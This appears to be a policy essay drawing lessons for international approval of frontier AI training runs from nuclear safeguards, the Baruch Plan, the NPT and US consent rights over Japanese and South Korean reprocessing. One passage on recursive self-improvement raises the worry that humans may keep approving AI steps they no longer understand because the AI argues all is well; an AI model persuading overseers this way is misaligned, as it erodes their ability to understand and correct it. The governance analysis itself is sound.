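# When states have let outsiders approve or inspect their strategic programmes, and what that implies for AI successor training

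## What it means to give outsiders a say over a national programme

Governments normally decide what weapons work, research and industry go on inside their borders. But since 1945 many have given other governments or international bodies some say, most often a right to visit sites and count what is there, and occasionally a power to refuse permission. Has any state let outsiders stop work it thought vital to its security or power, and if so, why did it agree?

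Artificial intelligence has made giving outsiders a say over a national programme a practical question. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools could in principle let one state forbid a particular AI training run in another. No state has that power today, so the evidence has to come from older fields.

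A strategic programme is work that a government considers important to its security or its standing among other powers, whether its own laboratories or private companies carry it out. Uranium enrichment counts, and so does a company's training of a leading AI model if the government sees it that way. Some strategic programmes matter more than others. Few governments would consider fumigating strawberry fields as important as enriching uranium, so a state that gives outsiders a say over fumigation may well refuse them one over enrichment.

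### Five forms of outside say

The weakest form is notification, in which a state tells others what it holds or is about to do, and they take its word. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, is close to this. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that it relies on voluntary information-sharing and has no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors revealed it.

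Routine inspection adds regular visits by inspectors to sites that the state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, does much of its work this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes inspectors measuring material on site, checking the layout of buildings and comparing what they find with the state's own accounts. However, a state that wants to hide a plant can simply not declare it. Baker records that the IAEA's older system, designed around declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

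Challenge inspections are meant to address that gap. A state that suspects another of a breach can request a short-notice visit to any site in that country, declared or not. This is more intrusive than a routine visit because the inspected state no longer chooses which sites can be inspected.

Notification and both kinds of inspection leave the decision about the work itself with the state. The IAEA cannot shut anything down. If its inspectors find something wrong, its board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or resort to military action. Inspection can deter a government that expects to be caught and embarrass one that has been, but the work has usually begun by the time anyone inspects it.

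Under a ban with exemptions, states agree to give up an activity, and any state that wants to continue some of it must ask an outside body for an exemption, which covers a stated amount for a stated purpose. Prior approval goes further still. The activity is lawful, but a state may not start a given project until an outside body has agreed. Being refused approval is probably harder for a state to accept than being refused an exemption, because it singles out one country's project, while a refused exemption returns the state to a rule that it has already accepted for itself and everyone else. A consent right is prior approval held by a single government. A supplier state keeps the power to refuse certain uses of what it has supplied, such as nuclear fuel.

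A veto, in the strict sense, is one outside party's power to stop an activity by withholding agreement. Only prior approval and bans with exemptions can include a veto, because only they let outsiders refuse. Whether they do depends on details that their names do not reveal.

### Who in effect holds the veto

The most important details are the voting rule, meaning how many members of the deciding body must agree, and the default rule, meaning what happens if the body reaches no decision. The effect of requiring consensus depends on the default. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the group's control lists. A technology stays off those lists unless every member agrees to add it, so one objector can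 prevent a restriction. In a body that licenses dangerous experiments, the same consensus rule would let one objector prevent an experiment, because the experiment could not go ahead without a licence.

An invented case shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose a government outside a council of 20 states asks the council for permission to begin a sensitive line of research. Only the rule changes, while the request, the members and their opinions stay the same. Thresholds count all 20 members, including those who abstain.

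| Rule | What lets the work start | What stops it | If the council reaches no decision | Who in effect holds the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to permit | 20 votes in favour | 1 member withholding its vote | The work does not start | Every member, alone |
| Majority to permit | 11 votes in favour | 10 members withholding their votes | The work does not start | Any group of 10 |
| Three quarters to block | 6 members declining to vote against | 15 votes against | The work goes ahead | Nobody short of a group of 15 |

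If 12 members favour the request and 8 oppose it, it fails under unanimity and succeeds under the other two rules. If only 6 favour it and 14 oppose it, it still goes ahead under the three-quarters rule, because blocking it takes 15 votes. The council formally has the power to forbid a request under that rule, but a government that can rely on the support of six members is unlikely to be blocked. If the government has its own seat and vote, it needs the support of only five others.

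Abstentions deserve more attention than they usually get. Suppose 9 members vote for a request, 4 vote against it, and 7 abstain to avoid giving offence. Under the majority rule, the request fails because it needs 11 votes and abstentions in effect count as refusals, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one. It would pass if the rule counted only the votes cast. Under the three-quarters rule, the request passes, with the seven abstentions counting as permission. Diplomats abstain often, so the way a rule treats abstentions can decide the outcome.

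The default can also change while the voting rule stays the same. For example, the majority rule could include a clause that treats a request as granted if the council has not voted within 60 days. Opponents would then have to get a vote held in time, and a boycott or a long argument about the agenda would help the applicant, whereas without the clause such delays help the opponents. Under New START, the 2011 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, a joint commission of the two countries decided by consensus. The US State Department complained to Congress in January 2023 that Russia had not met for a session since October 2021 and had refused to reschedule inspections after the pandemic pause. Because the default was no inspection, Russia could prevent inspections by staying away.

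The effect of a voting threshold also depends on who holds the votes. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The states with the most to inspect therefore have a strong position on the body that judges the inspections.

### Three routes to being bound

Some states accept a limit because they want it to exist, often on condition that others accept it too. Others accept one in exchange for something they want, such as fuel, technology or trade. Still others accept one under pressure, to avoid sanctions, attack or the loss of an ally's protection.

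Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, leans towards self-binding to explain why states accepted IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On that account, many governments believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and so accepted checks they would otherwise have thought burdensome or an affront to their sovereignty. This is surely partly right, but Finke's evidence is mostly President Kennedy's view of the danger, and the United States is one of the five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. American fear helps explain why Washington wanted other countries inspected, but it is less useful for explaining why those countries agreed. Exchange explains their agreement at least as well, since the IAEA also supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy.

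Real cases mix the routes. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions, but foreign governments had imposed those sanctions to bring about such limits. The route affects what happens afterwards, because a state that consented in exchange for benefits will tend to want to withdraw its consent when the benefits stop. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and brought its sanctions back, Iran kept complying for a while, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened.

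Self-binding has a different weakness, because whoever makes a commitment can usually withdraw it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has promised, for example, that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this period almost laughably short. A much longer wait would still give outsiders no say if Anthropic alone could decide when it ended.

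Treaties bind states more firmly than promises do, but most allow withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it gives notice and names the extraordinary events that prompted the decision. Even a strict outside veto therefore binds a state only while the state considers leaving worse than complying.

### What successor training is

Successor training means training a new AI model at the frontier of capability, with existing AI systems doing much of the research and engineering. People at AI companies used to write the code, plan the experiments and interpret the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, while humans kept their advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to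 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a later company figure that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a system able to do this entirely on its own was more likely than not by the end of 2028. The point at which recursive self-improvement begins is not sharply defined. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether the term already applies if humans only supply more hardware or approve proposed steps, and fears that they may keep approving steps they no longer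 understand because the AI argues that all is well.

If an international body had the power to approve successor training, a developer would have to submit its plans to that body and wait for an answer before starting any run of an agreed kind, and the developer's government would enforce a refusal. Baker imagines a modest version, in which the countries that lead in AI agree that training runs with certain high-risk characteristics need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that control at this stage is feasible because frontier training needs very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Anthropic is more doubtful, and says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Many of the other approval requirements discussed in this debate are much weaker. The 2024 statement by the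 International Dialogues on AI Safety, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, would forbid any AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval, but an engineer at the developer could give that approval. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but a national law of that sort would leave the final decision within the developer's own country. The current arrangement between the White House and American AI companies, an accord made in September 2026, leaves the companies to supervise themselves, which Basu (2026) describes as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

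### The choice of cases

The evidence comes from seven cases: nuclear safeguards, consent rights attached to nuclear supply, nuclear test bans, the Chemical Weapons Convention, exemptions under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, research on live smallpox virus, and the 2015 Iran deal. In each, outsiders gained, or tried to gain, a formal say over sensitive work on a state's own soil. The cases range from routine inspection to prior approval, and the states involved became bound by all three routes.

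The cases on the list could all have come from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history, along with the standard objections: nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology whereas AI has uses across the economy, private companies do much of the AI work, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, since it is worth knowing that a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI. That is fair, but the differences are still a reason to look at chemicals and viruses, where private industry or ordinary science was involved from the start.

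The seven cases include failures. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the United States left the Iran deal within three years. Even so, the selection leans towards acceptance, because a government that refuses at the first approach leaves no treaty and few records. The cases can therefore show that a state has accepted a given kind of outside say, and in what circumstances, but not how often states would accept it.

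## Nuclear safeguards, from the failed plan of 1946 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if all countries put the dangerous parts of nuclear industry under an international authority. The offer covered America's own plants and remains one of the most far-reaching proposals a great power has made for outside control of a strategic programme. The Soviet Union rejected it. The inspections that nearly every country accepts today came from a later, much more modest bargain, which left the strongest states largely uninspected.

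### What the United States offered

The proposal began as a study for the State Department. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to work out how international control could function. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed in March 1946, the consultants doubted that inspectors could enforce a promise to forgo the bomb while rival governments ran their own enrichment plants and large reactors, because the same plant can serve peaceful or military ends. They proposed that only an Atomic Development Authority be allowed to do such work. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a breach, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owner intends.

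The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could produce material for explosives, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would spread these plants among countries so that no single state would be left with most of them if the scheme collapsed. Countries could do less dangerous work themselves under licence. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval, obtain a licence and lease the fuel. Power reactors would face stricter conditions, such as a design that left no place to insert uranium or thorium, which a reactor can convert into bomb material.

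The licences rested on a false technical assumption, that the Authority could lease out "denatured" fuel which nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is impossible, though people believed in it at the time. The Authority would probably have had to run or inspect many more reactors than the consultants hoped.

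Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept international management of dangerous activities and licensing of the rest, but left more mining and refining to private firms. Its main addition was punishment for offences including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. The UN Charter lets each of the Security Council's five permanent members veto penalties, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave too little time for debate.

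Baruch was much vaguer about licensing. In the speech, he gave no voting rule for granting a licence and did not say what would happen if the Authority could not agree on an application. The public quarrel was therefore about who could block punishment. But the power to refuse a licence would have mattered more to a country that meant to build reactors and had no plans to cheat.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

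Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which proposed banning the bomb first. In Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Council could still impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

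Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The order of its steps gave him a good case. A survey of Soviet resources would have come early, before the United States had given up anything comparable, and Washington could then have abandoned the scheme and kept the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made much the same complaint at the time, saying that the Soviets had only two cards, the state of their research and the size of their uranium and thorium reserves, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Inspections would also have revealed which sites to bomb in a preventive attack.

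Moscow could expect to lose votes in the new Authority as well. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the majority on any control body might take one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill. The vote on Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 suggests Gromyko was right to worry. Ten of the commission's 12 members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so it went no further.

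The Soviet position changed during the autumn. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, uses Stalin's papers to describe the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's stance looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. On paper, Moscow accepted inspectors if they answered to a body in which it had a veto. Holloway doubts that either leader expected or even wanted an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasoned alternative to Baruch's plan was useful to him whether or not anyone accepted it.

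Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure to reach agreement "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. An inspection system thorough enough to reassure them would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. On this view, a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as rough military parity or fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia. Other historians they cite see slightly more chance of a deal. Vladislav Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in autumn 1945. Shane Maddock sees Baruch's plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, in which case nobody ever tested how Moscow would have responded to a sincere offer.

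Historians disagree about whether the plan could have succeeded, partly because they know much more about Washington than about Moscow, and partly because they differ over how much of the past to change when they imagine other outcomes. The Soviet papers give little reason to think it could. Stalin's programme was already ten months old when Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A plan with a fairer order of steps would have removed one good objection, but it would probably still have failed.

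### The bargain of 1968

The UN commission went on debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. President Eisenhower made the next, smaller attempt in 1953, when he proposed an international atomic agency. Governments established it as the IAEA in 1957.

The agency's statute retained a trace of the 1946 plans. For projects that the agency assisted, or that governments asked it to supervise, it could approve the design of a reactor and the method of extracting plutonium from used fuel, so as to keep them from serving a military purpose. Early safeguards were narrow. They applied to particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another, and a state could run other plants with no inspectors at all. (Suppliers could also attach consent rights of their own to what they sold.)

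The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968 and in force from 1970, widened the coverage of safeguards. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They also had to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, as *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons and had no duty to admit inspectors.

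In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to cooperate in developing it. The weapons states also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, although with no deadline and nobody to check their progress. Each inspected state gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, which for many governments was probably worth more than the promise of disarmament. West Germany and Japan also faced pressure to join from the United States, which they relied on for military protection.

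### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

The treaty contains little detail on how inspections should be done, so a committee of the IAEA's board negotiated a model text, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs an agreement based on this model takes on recurring duties.

It starts with a declaration. The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and supplies design information for every facility that handles it. The agency then divides the facilities into areas around which it can draw up accounts. For each area and period, the sum is simple:

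unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The operator supplies the figures, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and sampling. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

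The agency usually announces its visits in advance, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). For a routine inspection, it gives notice of at least 24 hours at plants with the most sensitive material and a week elsewhere, although it may make some visits unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as the officials do not delay or impede them, and a government can object to a particular inspector. At the end of the year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state, usually that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

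The formal aim of IAEA safeguards, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Both "timely" and "significant quantities" have numerical definitions. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The goals for detection time depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

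| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

A hypothetical plant shows why the goals are hard to meet. Suppose it turns 1,000 kg of separated plutonium a year into reactor fuel, and the measurements behind its annual account have a combined error (one standard deviation) of 5 kg, or 0.5%. Because of this error, even an honest operator will almost never report exactly zero unaccounted material. To limit false alarms to 5% of years, the agency has to set the alarm at about 8.2 kg, which is 1.645 times the error. If someone then steals 8 kg, a full significant quantity, the annual account will trigger the alarm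 slightly less than half the time. The theft would have to exceed 16 kg, about two bombs' worth, for the agency to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

An annual account would also be far too late, since the goal is to detect missing separated plutonium within one month. Monthly checks help a great deal against a sudden theft, because the measurement error on one month's material is much smaller. They help less against a thief who removes under 700 grams a month, since the loss can look like the error of an instrument that always reads slightly wrong. Seals and cameras partly make up for this by monitoring the routes along which plutonium could leave. The task is easier at a power reactor, because inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

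### Inspection without permission

The IAEA can only inspect and report, so a state in good standing may build an enrichment plant, separate plutonium and stockpile it, if it declares the material and admits inspectors.

Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, a government would have submitted a reactor design and waited for a licence. Governments now submit designs under INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, so that the IAEA can decide where to put its cameras and what to measure. The agreement omits the approval powers in the IAEA's statute and requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. Governments had been willing to discuss outside approval for individual projects that received international help, but they did not accept it as a general condition of having a nuclear industry.

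### How West Germany and Japan reduced the burden

West Germany and Japan resisted inspection even though the inspectors would have no power to refuse approval for their programmes. Both were building nuclear industries that would compete with American and British firms for exports. They feared that inspectors would take manufacturing secrets home and interrupt production, while the treaty exempted their competitors in the weapons states from inspection.

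West Germany won an important concession in the treaty. Its researchers had argued that inspectors need not move freely through a plant if instruments measured the material as it passed certain "strategic points", and the preamble endorses this principle. The agreements that states later signed also include it. *INFCIRC/214*, the IAEA's agreement with Iran, commits the agency to following the flow of material with instruments at such points and to using statistical techniques and random sampling.

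The model agreement also caps the agency's routine inspection effort. For a reactor, the cap is one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 working days. For plants handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, it rises with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant with four times as much material gets only about twice as many inspection days. Such limits gave companies some certainty about how much disruption to expect, and stopped the agency from sending more people merely because it was uneasy.

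States also disagreed about who would do the inspecting. West Germany and its partners in the European Community already had a regional inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want a second set of inspectors repeating its work. The treaty lets states conclude safeguards agreements as a group, and under the resulting agreement the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The European Commission (1979) recalled the negotiations as long and difficult. Japan then insisted on treatment no worse than Euratom's. It had signed the treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, a year after West Germany. Waiting gave both countries leverage, because the treaty would have been much weaker without two of the industrial states most able to build nuclear weapons.

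The United States and Britain helped to answer the commercial complaint. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities other than those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. The European Commission said the British agreement provided for safeguards similar to those in other member states under similar conditions. The offers were concessions to fairness, but they required fairly little of either government. Both kept their weapons work closed to inspectors, and the agency, whose budget was limited, inspected only some of the plants on offer.

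### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

The limits that made inspection acceptable also allowed Iraq to hide a large nuclear programme. Iraq belonged to the treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required it to admit inspectors on far more intrusive terms. They uncovered the secret programme, which included an effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Some of the programme was at the same complex that inspectors had been visiting. Iraq had also planned to take highly enriched fuel that was under safeguards and use it for a bomb before the next inspection.

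Iraq's agreement legally covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but in practice inspectors followed the declared material between strategic points and had little reason, information or authority to look elsewhere. Baker credits the Iraqi case with driving policymakers to strengthen the system considerably. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a facility. It also reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections, which are visits beyond the routine ones and can include places the state has not declared.

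Special inspections, like challenge inspections, can reach undeclared sites, but the IAEA requests them, whereas another state requests a challenge inspection. The first serious test came almost immediately, in North Korea. The country's agreement entered into force in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold the waste from this work, which could reveal how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit both sites.

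North Korea refused, calling the sites military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The board backed the request and set a deadline of one month. On 12 March, before the deadline, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The board found North Korea in breach and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production in a deal with the United States for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

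Inspection had succeeded in one sense, because the agency had detected the discrepancy and identified the right places to look. But it could visit them only if the host let inspectors in. The default favoured the refusing state, because there would be no visit unless the great powers acted. A special inspection is also a public accusation, which gives any agency good reason to use the power sparingly.

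The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in 1997, makes wider access more routine. A state that adopts it reports on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and related research. Inspectors can visit more places, though not anywhere they choose, and can take swabs to detect traces of undeclared work. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. States may arrange managed access to protect commercial or military secrets, for instance by covering equipment, while still letting inspectors resolve their question.

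Baker found no known major failure of the safeguards system in states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. But that record would not include a secret plant that nobody has discovered, and because the protocol is voluntary, governments with something to hide are less likely to adopt it.

### Coverage in 2026

Safeguards now reach almost every country. The IAEA applies them in 192 states (Madden, *Viewpoint*, 2026). At the end of 2024, four states without nuclear weapons had yet to bring a comprehensive agreement into force, according to Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Guinea and Somalia each brought one into force in 2026, along with an Additional Protocol (European Union, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

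The depth of coverage varies more. For 2025, the agency reached its "broader conclusion" for only 75 states, finding that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The European Union noted that evaluation was still under way for another 63 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Where a state has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the agency vouches only for the material the state has declared. NEI Magazine counted 45 such states at the end of 2023.

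The countries with nuclear weapons are still the exception. The IAEA applies safeguards in the five recognised weapons states only at selected facilities, according to its figures for 2024. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of listed items. North Korea admits no inspectors. After military attacks on Iranian sites, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran since June 2025. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

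## Consent rights attached to nuclear supply: Japan and South Korea

A supplier state with a consent right can sometimes forbid a plutonium plant, whereas the IAEA can only inspect one. The United States has used such rights against two close allies, Japan and South Korea. It let Japan run an existing plant within limits, and later agreed in advance to decades of further work. It stopped South Korea from buying a similar plant, and half a century later the two governments are still negotiating over whether South Korea may have one.

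Both disputes concern enrichment and reprocessing, the steps in the nuclear industry that lead most directly to a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium.

### How the American veto works

American law forbids significant civilian nuclear exports, such as reactors and their fuel, to any country without a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made the required terms much stricter. Under the conditions listed in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a buyer needs American approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material, passes it to a third country, or stores separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It also may not use anything it receives for a military purpose.

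The consent right depends on the material's origin, which is defined broadly. If a power company buys fuel from a Dutch enrichment plant and burns it in an American-supplied reactor, it needs American consent to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, because the plutonium formed inside American equipment. It would not need that consent if the reactor contained no American technology. Other suppliers attach their own conditions, so the company may need permission from several governments for one batch of fuel.

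The US Secretary of Energy handles requests, and a buyer has no permission unless the secretary approves. To approve reprocessing, the secretary must publish a finding that it will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", send Congress the reasons and wait at least 15 days. If the plant had not handled used fuel before March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must also find that approval would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the buyer could turn the material into a bomb.

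A buyer can physically go ahead without US consent. If it is then found to have materially violated its agreement, the president must end nuclear exports to it, but can waive the cut-off on security grounds. The United States can also demand its material and equipment back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards, although it would struggle to recover tons of radioactive fuel from an unwilling country. In practice, the strength of the veto depends on how much the buyer needs further US supplies.

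### Japan and the Tokai plant

By early 1977 Japan had built a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura, north-east of Tokyo, and wanted to use the recovered plutonium in advanced reactors. Japan got 75% of its energy resources from Middle Eastern oil states, according to a declassified American government paper released by the National Security Archive, and the 1973 oil embargo had shown how risky that was. But Japan also relied on the United States to enrich its reactor fuel, according to *Japanese may ask U.S. for stable uranium flow*, a February 1977 press report on Papers Past.

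President Carter, who took office that January, opposed reprocessing because it would spread material that governments could quickly turn into weapons. Under a 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel only after both governments determined that safeguards would be effective at the plant. This was formally a technical judgment, but Carter's officials used it to reopen the question of whether the plant should run at all.

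*Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) reports that the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, called the Tokai reprocessing plant the most critical issue between the United States and Japan. Mansfield recalled Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda calling it a matter of "life or death". The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mansfield with persuading Carter to back down for the sake of relations with Japan.

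Negotiators settled the dispute in Tokyo on 1 September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tons of American-origin fuel, less than half a year's work at the plant's design capacity. Japan would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of converting it into reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*. Used fuel is a little under 1% plutonium, so 99 tons would still yield several hundred kilograms, or dozens of the IAEA's significant quantities.

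The delay was still politically difficult in Japan. In a cable held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the American embassy predicted that the decision to delay the conversion plant would be "highly unpopular" within the company responsible for it and might hurt the governing party locally. Japan also set its own condition, that it would still get enough plutonium for research on advanced reactors.

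The permission was small and temporary, so Japan had to keep seeking approval. The two governments extended the deal until April 1981. A State Department telegram (1981) describes an interim agreement that January, which allowed 50 more tons in exchange for Japan taking no steps towards a new reprocessing plant before 1 June. Japan also needed approval to ship used fuel to Europe for reprocessing, and made the first such request under the 1978 law that August.

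By 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on nonproliferation, wanted to let Japan reprocess without asking for American approval each time, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. The Reagan administration relaxed control over Tokai in October 1981. Mansfield, still ambassador, called the restrictions a "thorn in the Japanese side", while Senator John Glenn objected to making an exception for Japan (National Security Archive, 2019).

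A new agreement, in force from July 1988, replaced case-by-case approval with consent in advance. According to Kerr and Nikitin, it gave Japan 30-year consent to send used fuel to Europe. The accompanying terms also covered reprocessing at listed plants in Japan. The United States could suspend its consent if it saw a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its security. American inaction, which had previously stopped the work, now allowed it to continue. The initial 30 years ended in 2018, but the agreement remains in force until one side terminates it.

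### South Korea's French plant

South Korea was in a weaker position than Japan, and its intentions were much more alarming. After the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, President Park Chung-hee, a military ruler, doubted that American protection would last. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites an American intelligence report that Park had told journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. His government was negotiating to buy a small reprocessing plant from France.

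Because the reprocessing plant was French, the United States had no consent right over its construction, but it did claim one over the fuel. In mid-1975 White House aides Jan Lodal and David Elliott told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Seoul had accepted "our tortured interpretation" of the existing nuclear agreement, under which Washington could veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors (*158. Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*). Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, obtained similar assurances. South Korea could still have bought the plant, but it would have had almost no fuel it was free to reprocess there.

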